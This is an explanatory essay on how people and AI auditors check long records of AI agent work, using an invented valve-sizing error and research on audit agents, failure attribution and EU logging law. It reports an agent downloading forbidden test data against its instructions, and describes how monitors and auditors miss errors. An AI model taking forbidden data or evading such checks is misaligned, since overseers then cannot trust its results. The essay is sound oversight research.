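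The empty row is the most useful part of the table, and it exists only because someone decided beforehand that an input sheet needs a check. LEDGER draws edges for things that happened, and Kim and colleagues leave highlighting unsupported claims and unchecked files to future versions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) has a stricter rule. Each claim must specify its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the claim is undecidable if required evidence is missing.

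For the valve, the firm could require the script's output, the list of inputs, each source document and an entry from its document register, which is an engineering office's list of current revisions. The office writes the register, which matters because an agent often records its own approvals, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out. The first claim reached the engineer as a finished number, but under this requirement it would have been marked as undecided because it had no register entry.

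### When a link is wrong or missing

This method could easily go wrong in the same session. Long after the calculation, the agent opened the current composition sheet to copy an equipment number into the memo. An AI tracer could reasonably mistake this for a check and draw a checked_by edge from the old sheet to that later step, which would fill the last row of the table. A reviewer who trusted the edge would approve the valve, with what looked like stronger evidence than the engineer had from reading only the memo.

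Even a graph with no false edges can hide the error. The current sheet is not on the path behind 780 mm² because the calculation never used it, so a reviewer who follows only supporting evidence will not see the value 36. None of LEDGER's six edge types represents contradiction, so the tracer cannot directly record that the two sheets conflict. Rasheed and colleagues' "contradicts" edge would make this possible, if the tracer detected the conflict.

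Tracers also miss evidence. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model pick out the web pages behind an agent's answer, and it found 86.3% of the pages that people had marked as evidence. About a fifth of the pages it picked were not evidence by the researchers' standard. The path from the first valve claim to the composition sheet has four edges. If a tracer independently found each edge with the same 86.3% probability, it would recover the whole path 0.863⁴ ≈ 55% of the time. Fixed rules can do better for some edges, such as the one between a script and its output. The edge between step 37 and the calculation is harder to trace because the number 44 passed through the model's own text.

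People seem to relax when they see links to evidence. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students to judge AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Some saw answers with coloured highlights that matched each fact to its source in the question, and others saw the same answers without highlights. The highlights made students faster and better at recognising correct answers. But on wrong answers, accuracy was 72.2% without highlights and 54.8% with them, little better than guessing. Individual results varied widely, but the drop is worrying because a reviewer's main job is to catch wrong answers.

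Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this with 14 people who checked web agents' answers. Live pages with the evidence highlighted made them more confident (6.05 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.82) but not significantly more accurate. They did no worse on the agents' wrong answers, perhaps because they could search and filter the pages themselves. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions. In the valve session, that would mean checking only that the agent had opened a composition sheet.

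One precaution is to let reviewers look beyond the evidence a model selected. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), readers successfully verified 94% of claims when they could read down a ranked list of evidence and stop when satisfied, compared with 74% when they got a fixed selection. The fixed selection often didn't contain enough evidence. For the valve, a list of every document that mentions the gas's composition would include the current sheet, even though it is not on the supporting path.

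The record can also mark which edges come from fixed rules and which a model inferred, much as K-Dense BYOK labels its file links, so that a reviewer can check the inferred ones first. Kim and colleagues suggest building the graph several times from the same session to see whether the edges stay the same. This would reveal edges that change between runs, but not an error that the tracer repeats in every run, such as labeling the copying of an equipment number as a check.

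## Experiments on finding errors with the full record

Most proposals for better records, including LEDGER, come without a test of whether they help reviewers find more errors. Queen and colleagues ran two such tests by planting false statements in AI-written research reports. Their system, DiscoveryAgent, does computer-based research in rounds, each devoted to one hypothesis. A director agent sends queries to other agents, which write code, analyse data or search the web. After each query, the system saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations, the results so far and a readable summary of the query and its answer. It also keeps every version of the code, labelled by round and query, so a scientist can trace a result to the code that produced it.

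Such a record is still far too long to read, so the system includes audit agents, which are separate AI agents that answer questions about the record by searching it and opening files. Both experiments used read-only audit agents, which cannot change or rerun the research.

### False claims in three records

The first experiment used the records of three systems that had worked on the same task, classifying stars by how their brightness varies. The systems were DiscoveryAgent, another automated research system called Kosmos, and a general coding agent that was repeatedly prompted to continue. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each system's final report and had Claude models rewrite 25 of them to be false. They did this five times per system, with a different selection of claims each time. The models altered numbers, exaggerated effects, removed caveats, or described validation steps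 that had never taken place.

The auditor then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. The score, F1, combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the auditor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, had an F1 score of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's record. An auditor that finds 24 of 25 errors and wrongly flags one other claim has an F1 of 0.96. With only the report, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent.

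With only the report, GPT-5.6-Sol must have left most of the false claims unflagged, which is reasonable when there is nothing to check them against. This would explain why its scores are below the 0.67 that an auditor would get by flagging every claim. An auditor that flagged four false claims and nothing else would score only 0.28.

Access to the record improved scores for all three systems, and DiscoveryAgent's record gave the best results. Two smaller auditors, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna, scored nearly as well as GPT-5.6-Sol on that record but fell further behind on the other two. Kosmos left 50 separate bundles of notebooks, transcripts and files, and the coding agent left one unstructured folder.

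The missed errors suggest why this mattered. Kosmos's altered report gave the rate of confusion between two rare classes of star as 34%, when the true figure was 43%. Only five of nine auditors noticed, because the correct figure was in a notebook's output rather than the main results table. In the coding agent's folder, several summaries mixed results from different versions of its model, and two of nine audits failed to recover the true scores for rare classes. Auditors who had the evidence in their files also missed the removed warning about reused data and the inflated coverage figure, both described earlier.

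This is good evidence that the arrangement of a record affects what an auditor finds. But the three systems had also done different analyses and made different claims, so some sets of false claims may have been easier to detect. Queen and colleagues had other AI models rate the difficulty of each falsified claim without knowing which system it came from, and DiscoveryAgent kept its advantage among claims of similar difficulty. A cleaner test would give auditors the same record in two arrangements. Another limitation is that the researchers designed DiscoveryAgent themselves.

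The score of 0.965 depends on half of the claims being false. Suppose an auditor catches 24 of every 25 false claims and wrongly flags one of every 25 true ones. If only one of a report's 50 claims is false, the auditor will flag about three claims on average, and about two of those will be true. Its F1 would then be about 0.49, although it judges each claim just as well.

A more serious limitation for engineering is that every planted error made the report contradict the record. The relief-valve memo agrees with its record, so an auditor could correctly label the 780 mm² figure "supported" without checking whether the composition sheet was current.

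Audit agents did find errors in the research itself during ordinary use. One found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data for a protein task against its instructions, and identified the round when this happened. The researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions and continued. In a genetics project, an audit revealed that the system had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so all genes beginning with "CD" counted as relatives. These cases are closer to the valve error, but they are individual successes, and nobody knows how many similar errors the audits missed.

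### Eight reviewers and 36 planted errors

The second experiment tested people. Queen and colleagues generated a research paper from an earlier stage of the protein project and asked AI models to propose ways of misrepresenting the results. The models made 75 proposals. The researchers removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those nobody could reasonably find in the time available, then inserted the remaining 36 errors into the paper.

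Eight machine-learning researchers reviewed it, timing themselves to a one-hour limit. Four of them, chosen at random, had the paper and the code. They could search the code for keywords but could not use AI tools. The other four had the paper, the code, the checkpoints and an audit agent that could search all of these.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
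| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The second group found 14 times as many planted errors per person as the first, but that ratio depends on a single error found in the first group. Its average of 0.25 means that one of its four members found one error and the other three found none. If one of those three had also found an error, the ratio would have been seven. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. If everyone in the second group outscored everyone in the first, a random division of the eight people would produce that outcome only once in 70 times.

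Two changes happened at once. The second group had a fuller record and an AI assistant, so the experiment cannot separate their effects:

| Planted errors found per person | No AI assistant | With an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | 0.25 | Not tested |
| Paper, code and checkpoints | Not tested | 3.50 |

Both missing combinations matter. People with the checkpoints but no assistant might have done no better than the first group, which would mean the fuller record was of little use to an unaided reader. People with an assistant but no checkpoints might have found nearly as many errors as the second group, which would mean the code was enough. Some planted errors may also have contradicted only the agents' logs, which the first group did not have. Removing the easy errors probably disadvantaged that group further, because a careful reader could have caught those from the paper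 alone.

GPT-5.6-Sol scored the results by comparing each finding with the list of 36 planted errors, without knowing which group the finding came from. It did this five times and gave the same answer every time for 53 of the 54 findings. The researchers decided two doubtful cases by hand. This makes the matching fairly reliable, but only for the planted errors. The researchers describe no check of whether the other 39 findings were genuine. Some of the first group's 20 unmatched findings may have been valid criticisms, since an AI-written paper can contain other mistakes, and some of the second group's 19 may have been false alarms from the assistant.

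Even in the better group, reviewers found only 3.5 of the 36 errors in an hour, or just under 10%. Reviewers working separately may find different errors, but a firm that relied on one such reviewer would still have about 32 errors in its paper.

### What people miss in an agent's record

The idea that more information can make people worse at spotting errors predates AI agents. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) varied the number of factors a predictive model used and whether people could see its internal workings. The experiments measured whether people could anticipate the model's predictions, how far they departed from them and whether they noticed its mistakes. People who could see the workings were worse at noticing large mistakes, and the researchers suggested information overload as the reason. Those models were tiny compared with an agent session, which may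 have hundreds of steps to read.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary display, which lists its actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it could not find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct figure.

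The second study tried three shorter presentations. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a written answer linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each presentation came with different tasks, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Participants' explanations are more useful. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, as it also would in the valve session.

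In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary display with one that linked the checklist to the full record. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two of them wrong, and had about five minutes per answer. Overall accuracy rose slightly with the new display, from 72.9% to 77.1%. But the new display did not seem to help people catch more errors, since participants approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole improvement came from correct answers. Participants rejected two of these with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

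People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 before. But those who approved a wrong answer were also more confident, rating their confidence at 4.82 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.64. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this. They had prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still received a tick. The difference between the displays may have been smaller because participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves, which an engineer can't do with a 400-step session in 11 minutes.

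A better display can still save time when readers know what they are looking for. *AgentGUI* (2026) gave eight people questions about an agent's activity, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. Compared with an existing dashboard, the new interface saved an average of 59 seconds on the first kind of question and 74 seconds on the second. Readers can look up the answers to both, but a reviewer of the valve memo would first have to think to ask about the composition sheet.

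Other studies suggest that reviewers often don't look for the right evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because their generic checks could not reveal them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb. It also cites a small study of four software engineers whose attention declined as the task went on.

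Luthra and colleagues counted errors from real work in the X-ray experiments at Brookhaven. The scientist detected 12% of the subordinate agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The lead agent caught between 41% and 48% of all errors in the record, including many of its own. These percentages cover only the errors that someone eventually corrected, so they leave out any that everybody missed, like the one in the valve memo.

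### Locating the faulty step

Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether AI models can find where a run went wrong. *TRAIL* contains 148 records of agents answering research questions or repairing software. Annotators marked 841 errors in these records. Labelling and checking took about two hours per record, or roughly 275 hours in total. Reviewers changed the labels on only 5% to 6% of the recorded operations they checked.

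The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified both the type and the location of 18% of the errors in the research records and 5% of those in the software records. The software records exceeded the input limits of three of the eight models. Scores tended to fall as records got longer. Models from late 2026 are much stronger, so these figures are mainly useful as a starting point.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the second benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The task is to name the agent responsible for the failure and the step with the decisive error. An error is decisive if replacing that action with a correct one would turn the failure into a success. When several steps qualify, the earliest counts. In the valve session, the decisive error is at step 37, because reading the current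 sheet there would have led to 862 mm² and a larger valve.

Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion. Some apparent mistakes by AI models may therefore be due to a wrong label, or may be defensible answers that differ from the label. *ReCast* (2026) describes a later version, Who&When Pro, that largely avoids this problem. It contains 12,326 runs that originally succeeded but failed after a known error was inserted.

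AI models have improved considerably on the original benchmark:

| Exact step identified | Best method in the 2025 paper | Influence graph with Claude Opus 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from automatically generated teams of agents | 14.2% (both kinds of log together) | 55.2% |
| Logs from a hand-built team of agents | 8.8% | 29.3% |

The 2026 results come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, whose method represents the influences between steps as a graph. The same model going through the logs step by step scored 42.4% on the first kind of log and 25.9% on the second. The graph method did clearly better on the first kind, but on the second it got only two more answers right out of 58. It also named the responsible agent correctly in 71.2% of the first kind and 63.8% of the second.

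Such scores probably would not carry over to a 400-step session. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a random guess found the exact step in 12% of the automatically generated logs, which suggests that a typical log has only about eight steps. Always naming the first step was correct in 15.9% of these logs. On the hand-built team's logs, a simple rule based on signs such as retries and repeated text did as well as GPT-4o, at 17.2%.

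An approximate answer could still be useful, since a reviewer can read the neighbouring steps. One step-by-step method tested in *DeFA* (2026) found the exact step in 22% to 27% of Who&When logs but came within three steps in about 60%. In an eight-step log, however, "within three steps" covers most of the log. Longer records show the difficulty better. On software tasks averaging about 120 steps, the method in *TRAJDEBUG* found the critical step in 24.4% of runs, the best result of the methods tested. The method's average across all domains was 34.1%.

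In all these benchmarks, the auditor is also told that something went wrong, which a reviewer normally doesn't know. The valve engineer had a memo that looked fine, so an auditor would have had to suspect an error before tracing it to step 37.

### Letting AI read the record

The engineer could still give the log to an AI auditor and ask what is wrong with the memo, and there is a strong case for doing so. The auditor can open any of the 400 steps in seconds and make comparisons that no engineer would have the patience for, including all 1,770 possible pairings of the session's 60 files. Unaided people perform so poorly in these experiments that even an auditor that misses some errors could easily be an improvement, since an engineer with 11 minutes will probably miss more.

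An auditor given the full log may not read all of it. Queen and colleagues' audit agents search for relevant files and open them as needed, which is sensible with a long record. But the auditor has to decide what to search for, as a person would. If it only looks up the source of the 780 mm², it will read the same sheet as the agent that made the mistake.

A second reading is most valuable when the two readers make different mistakes. Suppose two auditors each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors will get past both. But if 8% of errors are of a kind that neither can detect, at least 8% will get past both, and adding a third auditor with the same weakness will hardly help. Models trained on similar data may well share such weaknesses.

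One precaution is to use an auditor from a different developer. In the first experiment by Queen and colleagues, Claude models directed DiscoveryAgent's research and falsified the claims, while GPT models did the auditing. The experiment had no Claude auditor for comparison, so it can't show how much the precaution helped. Using a different model also doesn't solve the problem when the record itself is misleading. If the outdated composition sheet had a file name ending in "final", any auditor might mistake it for the current one.

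How thoroughly an auditor checks can also depend on what it is told about the work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI reviewer check briefs from another AI system, which made errors in 30% of them. When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no brief reached the client with a wrong figure. When it was told that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. The experiment used a single model, whose instructions included the costs of checking. Still, a firm that tells its auditor that the sizing agent is highly reliable may get a less thorough audit.

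Someone therefore has to check the auditor, and people are not especially good at that either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately put errors in some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A second AI system could check the first, but it would need checking too.

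Nobody has to trust an auditor whose findings cite the record, because the findings can be checked. Suppose the auditor reports that one step used a molecular weight of 44 from an old sheet, and that a later step opened a newer sheet with 36. The engineer can open both passages, redo the calculation and confirm the error within minutes. As with a machine-checked proof, checking the result is easy even if finding it was hard. In the second experiment by Queen and colleagues, a participant used evidence in this way to challenge the audit agent. The agent had reported a numerical error, but withdrew the claim after the participant pointed to a figure in the paper and the agent recognised that the two numbers measured different things.

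Some newer systems require such citations. The verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) reports an error's location only if verified evidence cites it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether AI monitors can find important choices that an agent never mentioned to its user, and whether they can point to evidence that the user can check. The valve agent's use of an outdated sheet is close to that kind of choice, although it may not have been deliberate.

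Citations protect the engineer from false alarms, but they do little about missed errors. If the auditor replies that it found no problems, the engineer has no cited passage to check. The auditor may have compared every input with the current documents, or it may have looked at the sizing script and stopped. For a safety valve, a missed error is more dangerous than a false alarm, and it also leaves the engineer feeling reassured.

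The engineer can reduce this risk by asking the auditor to list what it checked as well as what it found, and to cite a document that confirms each input. A blank beside the molecular weight would then stand out, but the checklist would still cover only the kinds of error people expect.

To find out how often an auditor misses errors, a firm has to test it on work with known errors. If the auditor misses a fraction *q* of errors, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent errors is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/q. To show with 95% confidence that the auditor misses fewer than 1% of errors, the firm would need to plant about 300 errors, and the auditor would have to catch them all. *Counting the Bandages* recommends 3/q clean audits, where *q* is now the highest acceptable error rate, before anyone says that a type of work no longer needs review. It also warns that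 planted errors can make detection look better than it is. An outdated composition sheet with a plausible name would be a fairer test than an altered number in the memo.

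## Rules that require records to be kept and rules that require them to be understood

Some laws require a firm only to keep a log, whether or not anyone reads it. Others require that a particular person be able to understand the record, or give a person the right to an explanation of the recorded decision. The EU's AI Act imposes both kinds of duty. Drug manufacturers have been subject to both for decades, and their regulators have had to deal with audit trails too cluttered to review.

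### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted by the EU in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for high-risk AI systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides on loans, and AI safety components in products and critical infrastructure. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it at work.

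Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German electrical engineering association, sets out the three purposes that the logs have to serve:

1. detecting situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
2. helping the provider to monitor how the system performs after its release
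3. helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. As Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) points out, Article 12 prescribes no format. Article 12 also doesn't mention tamper-proofing, so a firm that wants to prove its log is unaltered has to add a safeguard such as a hash chain.

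The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. As with the valve approval, a name in the log does not show what that person looked at.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms that they now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

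If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A recruitment system that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the logs that an identical system would need if it went on sale in January 2028.

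The valve agent probably falls outside these duties. Pressure equipment is among the Act's regulated products, but an AI system in this category is high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component of it. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council redefined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI controller that decided when to open the valve would fit this definition, but an agent that calculates the valve's size beforehand is not a component of any product, even though its mistake could cause the same accident.

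### What the logging standards require

Article 12 is short, and technical standards will supply most of the detail. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Two standards cover AI system logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act.

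When Smith wrote in June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 was out for comment. The project entry for *Artificial intelligence* at DIN, the German standards body, gives the international standard a 2026 number but still labels the European version "FprEN", the prefix for a final draft. Catalogue entries list publication dates of June 14, 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 and May 30, 2027 for prEN 18229-1. Even if the standards bodies meet these dates, providers will have only about six months before the first high-risk rules apply.

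The development of these standards is itself hard for outsiders to follow. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised this with the Commission in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27.

CEN-CENELEC's draft international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), recognizes that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The same problem is used to argue for recording everything, but the draft instead calls for selecting events by risk and requires the provider to justify the selection.

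| Clause | Subject | Applied to the valve session |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Logging and use of logs | Links between related events where risk requires them, and documented reasons for the choice of events | The agent's provider would have to explain why file reads are or are not in the log |
| 6. Design | Events selected by risk, with suitable timestamps | A source document for a safety calculation is a strong candidate |
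| 7. Triggers | Operation, automated monitoring and human oversight | Step 37 was not an error, an unusual input or an attack |
| 8. Information to log | Required and recommended details | The revision number would be more useful than an error code |
| 9. Storage and access | Access for third parties, users and providers | The checking engineer would need permission to open the log |
| Annex A | An optional example of a data structure | The firm could adapt it |

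VDE reports that clause 8 covers error codes, severity, retries and recovery steps in some detail. This information helps when software fails visibly, but the software worked perfectly at step 37.

The draft is much less strict about whether people can understand the logs. It defines a "log user" as an organisation or entity that accesses, reviews or analyses logs, but doesn't specify what that user must be able to find out. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Under the draft, logs *can* be human-interpretable, meaning that people such as auditors can understand them without complex tools, and entries *should* be interpretable over time. According to the introduction, the value of logs depends on this, yet none of these provisions requires a provider to produce a log that a person can read.

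The May 2026 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* comes closer to specifying who will read the records and what they need to find out. In the context of Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if a competent authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and operated within its intended purpose.

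The valve log could easily pass this test. Presumably the agent was the version its provider had released, and sizing a valve was within its intended purpose. An authority could verify both from the log without discovering that the valve is too small. The definition doesn't include the engineer who relies on the output or anyone who works near the vessel, and it sets no limit on how long verification may take.

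Two other provisions would help more. The draft defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. A provider could treat the missing check on the composition sheet as an event and log it, although someone would first have to decide that the check was expected. The draft also requires providers to consider whether any foreseeable harm is irreversible. If it is, they must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. An undersized relief valve may cause no trouble until the first serious upset, perhaps ten years later, so six months would be far too short a time to keep the logs.

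The rest of CEN-CENELEC's draft groups events by the purposes in Article 12 and has providers continually reassess which events to log. Anyone who follows the draft must also comply with parts of ISO/IEC 24970.

Part 1 was originally meant to cover the people who read the logs as well. An older entry at Serbia's standards institute, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, describes it as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since split these subjects into three parts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists transparency as Part 2, and DIN (2026) invited comments on Part 3, human oversight, until October 7. Each document is now more manageable, but a firm could build its logs to Part 1 and leave a different team to work out who can read them.

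### Instructions for reading the logs

Article 13 of the AI Act links recording to understanding. It requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to the deployer. Where relevant, the instructions must describe how the deployer can properly collect, store and interpret the logs. Help Net Security compares this to a technical integration guide.

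Such a guide would address one cause of unreadable logs, their unfamiliar vocabulary. For the valve agent, it might explain that a certain event means "the agent opened a file", that the entry includes the file's revision, and that a later entry with the same document number but a different revision deserves attention. An engineer with this page could find the two composition sheets with a short search. But the provider writes the guide before the session and cannot know that this job will go wrong over a molecular weight. A guide that only defined the event codes, however clearly, would still leave the engineer with 400 steps to read.

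Other articles concern the reader's abilities. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 obliges deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Parliament and Council have weakened the more general duty in Article 4, which used to require all providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Providers and deployers now need only take measures to support the development of that literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

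The same amendments give the EU's AI Office unusual powers over the systems it supervises, which include those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. During an inspection, its officials may ask people for oral or written explanations of documents and record the answers. The Office may also order a firm to provide access to an AI system and explain it, and the firm risks a fine for a misleading reply. An inspector who can ask "which sheet did the 44 come from?" doesn't need to find step 37 unaided. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation through the market authorities in "accessible language and machine-readable format", which covers both people and software, since they need different things from the same record.

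### Audit trail review in medicines manufacture

The US rules for electronic records in medicines and other regulated products, 21 CFR Part 11, date from 1997. A firm must be able to produce accurate and complete copies of its records, in both human-readable and electronic form, for inspectors to review. Secure, computer-generated audit trails must show when an operator created, changed or deleted a record, and a change may not obscure the earlier value.

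The "human readable" requirement is easy to meet. All 2 million tokens of the valve log would qualify because they are plain text. Part 11 is more useful on approvals, because it requires an electronic signature to include a name, a time and the signature's meaning, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. If the valve engineer had signed for "review", the firm could at least ask what the review consisted of.

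Annex 11 of the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers computerised systems. Under clause 9 of its 2011 version, manufacturers should consider, based on a risk assessment, keeping an audit trail of all GMP-relevant changes and deletions. They should document the reason for each change. The trail must be convertible to a "generally intelligible form", and someone must review it regularly. Article 12 of the AI Act does not include a duty to review records.

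Inspectors do not expect anyone to read an audit trail from end to end. The UK medicines regulator, in its 2018 guidance on data integrity, accepts that a review need not include every log-in or keystroke. The US Food and Drug Administration, in guidance from the same year, compares reviewing an audit trail to looking for crossings-out on paper. Whoever checks a record should also check the changes to it. If the rules require the record to be checked before a batch leaves the factory, the changes should be checked by then too.

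Suppose, in an invented example, that a laboratory tests whether tablets contain between 95% and 105% of the labelled dose. The instrument separates the ingredients of a dissolved tablet and draws a peak for each. The area under a peak shows how much of the ingredient is present, so the result depends on where the peak begins and ends. The software normally sets these boundaries, but an analyst can move them. One day's trail has 600 entries, mostly log-ins, pressure readings and alarms. The reviewer filters for manual changes to results and finds three, including this one:

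| Time | User | Old result | New result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:52 | Analyst B | 94.2% | 95.3% | "Integration error" |

The change turned a failing result into a passing one. The reviewer opens both versions of the peak, checks whether the laboratory's procedure allows manual boundaries, and then looks at the other samples from that day. If the software misplaced the boundaries on all of them and the analyst made the same correction each time, the explanation is plausible. If the analyst adjusted only the failing sample, the laboratory has to investigate before it releases the batch. An inspector can later choose another change from the trail and ask the firm to show how it reviewed that one.

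This works because the reviewer knows which kind of entry to look for and can filter out the rest. Many systems make filtering difficult. In a 2022 concept paper on revising Annex 11, European and international medicines inspectors complained that systems generate vast numbers of alarms and events and often mix them with audit trail entries. They wanted users to be able at least to sort the two. They also thought the 2011 text explained the purpose of audit trail review poorly, and said a review should focus on manual changes, including the reasons given and any changes made at unusual times or by unusual users.

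Section 12 of the draft revision, which the European Commission published in July 2025, would make much of this mandatory. Systems would automatically log users' manual interactions, show who changed what, when and why, with the old and new values, and prompt users for a reason when they change a value. Ordinary users could not edit the trail or switch it off, and reviewers could sort and search it. People not directly involved in the work would review the trail, concentrating on the riskiest changes and finishing in time for the batch's release. The public consultation closed on October 7, 2025.

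Manufacturers can reasonably object to parts of the draft. The 2011 text lets a firm decide from a risk assessment whether a system needs an audit trail at all, while the draft would make audit trails standard wherever users can change data or settings. Older laboratory instruments may be unable to sort entries or prompt users for reasons, and replacing them costs money even where the risk is low. Prompting users after every change may also produce hundreds of stock phrases like "integration error". A trail of *all* manual interactions could bring back some of the clutter that the inspectors wanted to remove. The best reply is that the draft still lets firms choose what to review based on risk, so a longer trail need not take longer to review, provided the sorting works.

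AI agents cause a more basic problem for this approach. In a medicines laboratory, manual changes are a good guide to what a reviewer should check, because people can make mistakes or be tempted to improve a result. In the valve session, a reviewer who filtered the log for manual interactions would see only two entries, a person's instruction and their approval of the memo. If the firm counted the agent as a user, the filter would also keep the agent's file edits, but it would still drop step 37, in which the agent only read a file. The rules for agents would need a different filter, such as one that keeps every document that supplied an input to a calculation.

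Alongside the revision, the Commission published a draft of a new Annex 22 on AI, which would avoid the problem in critical applications by excluding models like the valve agent. The draft allows only static models, which do not learn during use, and they must give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models should not make decisions that directly affect patients' safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, firms should record which features of the data contributed to a decision when they test the permitted models. If a model rejects a vial from a photograph, a heat map can show whether the decision was based on a crack or on a reflection in the background. A specialist can check this at a glance, which is hardly possible with a log of the model's calculations.

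The draft also covers people who make decisions with the help of a model. If a firm has tested the model less thoroughly because a person will check its output, the firm should keep records of that checking and may need to have a person review every output.

### The right to an explanation: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Inspectors and engineers have some training in the records they read. The customer in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided on February 27, 2025, had none. A mobile phone operator had refused the customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had made the assessment.

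The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data to get the result. A general description of how credit scoring works would not be enough.

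The Court then ruled out two ways of disclosing too much. A company does not satisfy the duty by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail. The reasoning goes from the purpose of the right to the form of the explanation:

1. People need the information in order to use their other rights, which include giving their point of view and contesting an automated decision.
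2. They can do so only if they understand how the company used their data.
3. The GDPR also requires companies to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.
4. A complex formula is not intelligible to most people, and a list of every step is not concise.

A company therefore cannot defend itself by showing that its records are complete. If it sent the customer its entire log, it would disclose more than the law requires but still fail to explain the decision.

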